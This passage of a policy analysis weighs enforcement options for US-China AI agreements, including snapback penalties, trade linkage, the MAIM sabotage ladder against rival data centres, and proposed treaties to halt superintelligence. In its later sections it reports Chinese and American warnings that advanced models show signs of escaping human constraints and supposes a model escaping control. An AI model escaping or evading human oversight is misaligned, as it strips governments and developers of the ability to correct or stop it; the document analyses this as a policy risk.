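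The Iran nuclear deal had a more precise version, known as snapback. A party could complain to the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but China and Russia refused to recognise them. Governments can make a penalty return automatically on paper, but each government still chooses whether to apply it.

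The truce is cruder because both countries' measures come back when it lapses, which hurts the victim as well as the cheat. It can also lapse when nobody has cheated. If each renewal has a 5% chance of failing over something unrelated, an agreement renewed once a year has an 86% chance of lasting through three years of renewals, while one renewed every two months has only a 40% chance because it has to survive 18 renewals.

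Longer terms have the opposite problem. If the terms lasted a year and neither side could leave early, a government caught cheating in February could keep receiving the agreement's benefits until the following January. The other side needs to respond to the most tempting kinds of cheating within a quarter or two.

The governments could enforce a compute limit by tying the penalty to an inspection. Washington could release a batch of chips each quarter after inspectors had found a sample of China's registered chips where they should be. Beijing could release rare-earth licences after a similar check at American data centres. A failed check would stop the next batch without ending the whole agreement. This wouldn't work for human control of weapons, because there is almost nothing to count, or for incident reports, because a quarter without one may mean only that no incidents occurred.

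### Threatening to disable a rival's project

The threat of losing rare earth supplies may not deter a country that is about to gain an unanswerable lead by cheating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a penalty for that situation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and present it as a description of the current situation, not as a call for attacks.

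They set out a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly hacking data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Attacking those sites with missiles or other weapons.
5. Attacking many data centres, or threatening things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a large project could not protect itself. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They dismiss an agreed halt to AI development because armies want the abilities it would ban. They expect countries to break any such treaty unless it is backed by verification and a threat of force.

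One advantage of sabotage over trade penalties is that a country could still damage a rival's data centre after falling far behind in AI, when it would most need a way to punish that rival.

Some of the threats are much easier to believe than others. Suppose a government would suffer 1,000 units of harm if a rival's project succeeded. A missile strike would stop the project but carry a 10% chance of a war causing 5,000 units of harm, or 500 on average. The strike makes sense only if the project has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. Secret sabotage that worked equally well and caused the government 20 units of harm would make sense at 2%. A threat to fire missiles at a nuclear-armed country is therefore likely to be a bluff until the project is nearly finished.

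The threat of secret sabotage is believable but doesn't deter very well. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which helps hide an attack. For the same reason, a developer whose run failed might not realise anyone had attacked it, or might blame a rival that had done nothing. Sabotage may also cause only a delay. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them.

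*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated something like this and suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But that promise would also need enforcing, and the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want developers to protect their models from thieves and terrorists, and much of that protection would keep out a rival's saboteurs too.

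A government would also have to know which project to attack. MAIM's proponents answer that the threat of sabotage gives countries leverage to demand inspections, so that data centres that only serve customers could be spared from attack. This is sensible, but it means that MAIM needs much of the verification that a treaty would need. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University object to nuclear comparisons in general. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, they argue that AI works too differently from nuclear technology, and that Cold War thinking leaves out everyone except the two main rivals. If a Chinese company trained a model on chips it rented in Malaysia, for example, an American attack would hit Malaysia.

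MAIM might help enforce a compute limit, since a very large secret run is the kind of project it is meant to stop. But it could discourage incident reporting, because a government that admitted losing control of a powerful new model would be telling its rival which project to sabotage.

### Tying AI promises to trade

Governments can also strengthen a weak promise by tying it to a stronger one. Suppose a country would gain 8 by breaking an AI promise and lose 5 when its rival stopped cooperating on AI. It would gain 2 by breaking the trade truce and lose 9 when trade cooperation ended. If the governments agree that breaking either agreement ends both, a country that breaks one has no reason to keep the other. Breaking both would gain it 10 and lose it 14, so it does better by keeping both.

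| Agreement | Gain from breaking it | Loss from retaliation | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI promise alone | 8 | 5 | No |
| Trade truce alone | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Both, tied together | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| Trade truce alone, once the country has other suppliers | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Both, tied together, once the country has other suppliers | 10 | 9 | No |

The threat of a trade cut-off is stronger than a trade truce needs, so tying an AI agreement to the truce makes up for the weak penalty for breaking the AI agreement. But once a country has found other suppliers and fears a cut-off less, both agreements collapse, even though the truce would have survived on its own.

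Tying an AI agreement to the truce also exposes it to disputes in which nobody has broken an AI promise. If the truce has an 80% chance of lasting the year, the AI agreement has a 95% chance, and the risks to them are independent, the chance that both last is only 76%.

China linked subjects in this way when it suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, but Xi raised AI in Shenzhen three days after the new chip rule came out. Because tariff negotiators are leading the AI talks, trade and AI are already partly linked, whether or not anyone intended it.

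The right strategy depends on the promise. Governments gain little by cheating on incident reporting, and it is most useful during a quarrel, so they should keep it apart from trade. Cheating on a compute limit offers a large reward, so the limit probably needs penalties from outside AI. In principle, the governments could agree that cheating on compute would bring back trade penalties, but that a tariff dispute would not suspend the compute limit. Neither could stop the other from suspending the limit over tariffs anyway, although American and Soviet naval officers kept up their yearly meetings through much worse quarrels than those over tariffs.

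### Pressure before agreement

McGuire argues that the United States should keep chips out of its AI talks with China and discuss only safety, while closing every gap in its chip export controls. He expects the tighter controls to widen the American lead in AI from about eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then be worried enough about American AI to accept limits on its own development in return for even modest limits on the United States.

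McGuire considers two alternatives and rejects both. Loosening the controls would let China catch up and leave Washington hoping for goodwill. Waiting for a disaster might eventually work, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis. But waiting would mean gambling on surviving the disaster.

His case is strongest on incentives. A country that expects to lose a race should be more eager to limit it than one that expects to catch up. Xi's friendliness in Shenzhen also suggests that tighter controls would not necessarily end the talks.

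He is less convincing on why Washington would still offer China anything once it was two years ahead. He accepts that China would have little leverage by then. Chinese officials can foresee this too, which gives them a reason to resist now, before their position gets worse. Cutting off all chip sales would also leave Washington unable to threaten a cutoff, so it could only offer to start selling again.

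McGuire could reply that the United States would still want China's help, since a terrorist with a bioweapon designed by a Chinese model would threaten both countries. This is a good reason to expect joint rules against misuse, but not to expect Washington to limit its own best models. His strategy would look mistaken if the controls closed the gaps but the American lead stayed at about eight months, or if the lead doubled but China offered no more than before.

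### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute would avoid the problem of enforcement by making no binding commitments. It favours continuous dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms, and it objects to anything that would slow American developers. A country that signs no agreement can't end up keeping a limit that its rival has secretly dropped. R Street also argues that the Treasury, which leads the American side, should not set technical norms for AI safety and may be tempted to produce commitments that look good at a summit.

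The institute praises the Cold War hotline as an example of useful talk, but the United States and the Soviet Union created it by signing an agreement that specified the equipment and cable routes. A similar agreement on which AI incidents to report, and how fast, would not slow any developer. R Street would presumably reply that talks drift and that modest rules lead to ambitious ones. That worry is reasonable for compute limits but rather weak for alert procedures. It would look weaker still if an AI system caused serious harm across the border and neither government used the channel because they had never agreed when to use it.

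Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, also want talks without a treaty, but have a more developed idea of what the talks are for. Experts from both governments would regularly compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks. The talks would cover hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would act in exchange for action by the other, an approach MacCarthy and Schonander call "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan.

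Parallel actions are attractive because they are self-enforcing. MacCarthy and Schonander read the Lima statement this way, since each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. In their view, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. Similarly, if Chinese experts learned a better way to test whether a model can help design a virus, they would have good reason to use it whatever the Americans did.

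A dialogue without bargaining can produce only the precautions that a country would take alone. Delaying a profitable model for three months of tests, for example, may be worthwhile only if the rival delays too, and that would require bargaining. The dialogue might also exclude what Chinese experts most want to see. According to Brookings, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, and in June the US government restricted foreign access to it. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave such access off the agenda because it is politically impossible in Washington.

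Under the Brookings approach, the talks might reach red lines and limits on releases later, once the two sides trust each other more. The approach would have failed by its own standard if experts met for several rounds and neither country changed how it tests its models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment is less patient. His *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) rejects both a grand treaty and waiting until China is desperate, but also warns that sticking to what the two sides can agree on today could leave them with outdated rules.

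### A treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is based on a much more pessimistic view of the risk. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training, track chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while letting people keep using today's AI. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, hotlines and shared tests would not prevent that, and the losses from a halt would be small by comparison.

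Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist, and Trump's public statements support this. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", according to The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026). He also wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A government that believes this will see a halt as giving up its chance to win.

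MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives a more encouraging view of the Chinese government. It collects Chinese statements in favour of coordination, including a July speech in which Xi called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". These statements show that Chinese leaders want to be heard calling for coordination, but they don't show what those leaders would give up for it.

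The best reply to the charge of naivety is that governments can change their minds quickly, and a prepared text would then save months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this might happen. In one of its scenarios, an American company automates almost all remote work at a time when the United States owns about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that superintelligence will follow and threatens war. The two governments then agree to monitor mainly the United States, since China has few chips to monitor, and China may get older American models or a share of the economic gains in return.

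In this scenario, the threat of war produces the deal, so there is a deal only if Washington believes the threat. The scenario also reverses the usual American worry about Chinese cheating, because China would be the one demanding inspections. The hope behind the MIRI treaty would be much weaker if both governments publicly acknowledged that a powerful model had escaped human control and then went on to train bigger ones.

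### What Chinese authors propose

Chinese writers tend to start with chips, which the Fudan researchers call the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. They point out that around the time of the May summit, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, and a House committee advanced a bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. On this view, Washington asks China for restraint while trying to keep it from competing.

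The objection has some force. Export controls already limit China's compute, so a treaty that added a common ceiling and left the controls in place would constrain China twice. The controls also make American talk of shared safety look like part of the competition. But Washington never promised in any published text to stop tightening them, and China widened its own export controls in the middle of trade talks. If Washington sold the restricted chips first, it would give up much of its leverage before China had promised anything.

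The H200 offers a partial test of whether export controls are to blame for the lack of progress. Washington relaxed its rules on the chip in January 2026, and China has made no public promise on AI safety in return. But the terms were unattractive, and Trump had not asked for a promise. A better test would be for the United States to sell China large numbers of chips on stable terms. If Chinese negotiators still offered only general principles, it would be hard to keep blaming export controls.

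Official texts recommend starting with easier subjects. Qiushi's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, suggests climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It also proposes a central role for the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. Projects on these subjects are easy to agree on and give officials practice at working together. But both governments want better flood warnings anyway, so cooperation on them is little evidence of whether either would comply with a compute limit. If several of these projects succeeded and the talks on military AI still made no progress, that would be evidence against the idea that trust spreads from easy subjects to hard ones.

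Scholars have had more time than officials to build trust. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with Brookings since October 2019.

Some Chinese experts want to go much further. In a conversation published by People's Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi called for an efficient international body with the power to enforce its decisions. He said it was better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush and risk irreversible disaster. This is closer to MIRI's position than to Fudan's. But the two strongest countries would still have to accept the body's penalties. Zeng's view is also not necessarily his government's. McGuire cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages.

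### Whether Beijing's alarm is cheap talk

The same *Qiushi* essay, published on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

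Suspicion is reasonable because China is behind and gains if fear slows the leader down. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development, and blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. Two months earlier, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and seen calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. An article on Tsinghua CISS's website treats talk of AI risk as strategic on all sides. It argues that American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley look indispensable, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

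On the other hand, *Qiushi* is written for party members, who look to it for guidance. A leadership that only wanted to frighten Americans could have chosen an English-language newspaper. Telling officials that AI might threaten human survival could also make it harder to push them to adopt AI everywhere. But the warning is one sentence in a long essay, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

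A rough calculation shows how much the essay should change an American official's view. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders are seriously worried about losing control of AI. Suppose also that worried leaders would be 60% likely to allow such an essay, and unworried leaders who wanted to slow the United States would be 30% likely to allow it. The essay should then raise the official's estimate from 30% to 46%, a real change but not enough to base a treaty on.

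It would also be a mistake for Chinese officials to treat Trump's remarks as a reliable guide to American policy. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs reports. Outside government, the two countries may be closer than their leaders' statements suggest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technology and policy experts were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, much like their American counterparts.

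Each government's actions are better evidence than its speeches because they take some effort. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes a Chinese safety framework from 2024 that covers loss of control, a fuller version from 2025, and new rules meant to keep users in charge of what AI agents do. The United States has an executive order under which AI companies work with the government to manage risks, according to Brookings. But both governments could want these measures simply to protect consumers and networks, and neither set stops a company from training a more powerful model.

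A credible signal would have to slow down something the government wants. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That would be a step towards the rapid self-improvement that Qing Yuan warns about. If Beijing made Zhipu wait until outside experts had tested the model, it would risk falling further behind the United States, and a government that was only pretending to be worried would probably not take that risk. If Zhipu goes ahead without any new restriction, American officials will have good reason not to treat the essay as evidence that Beijing is worried.
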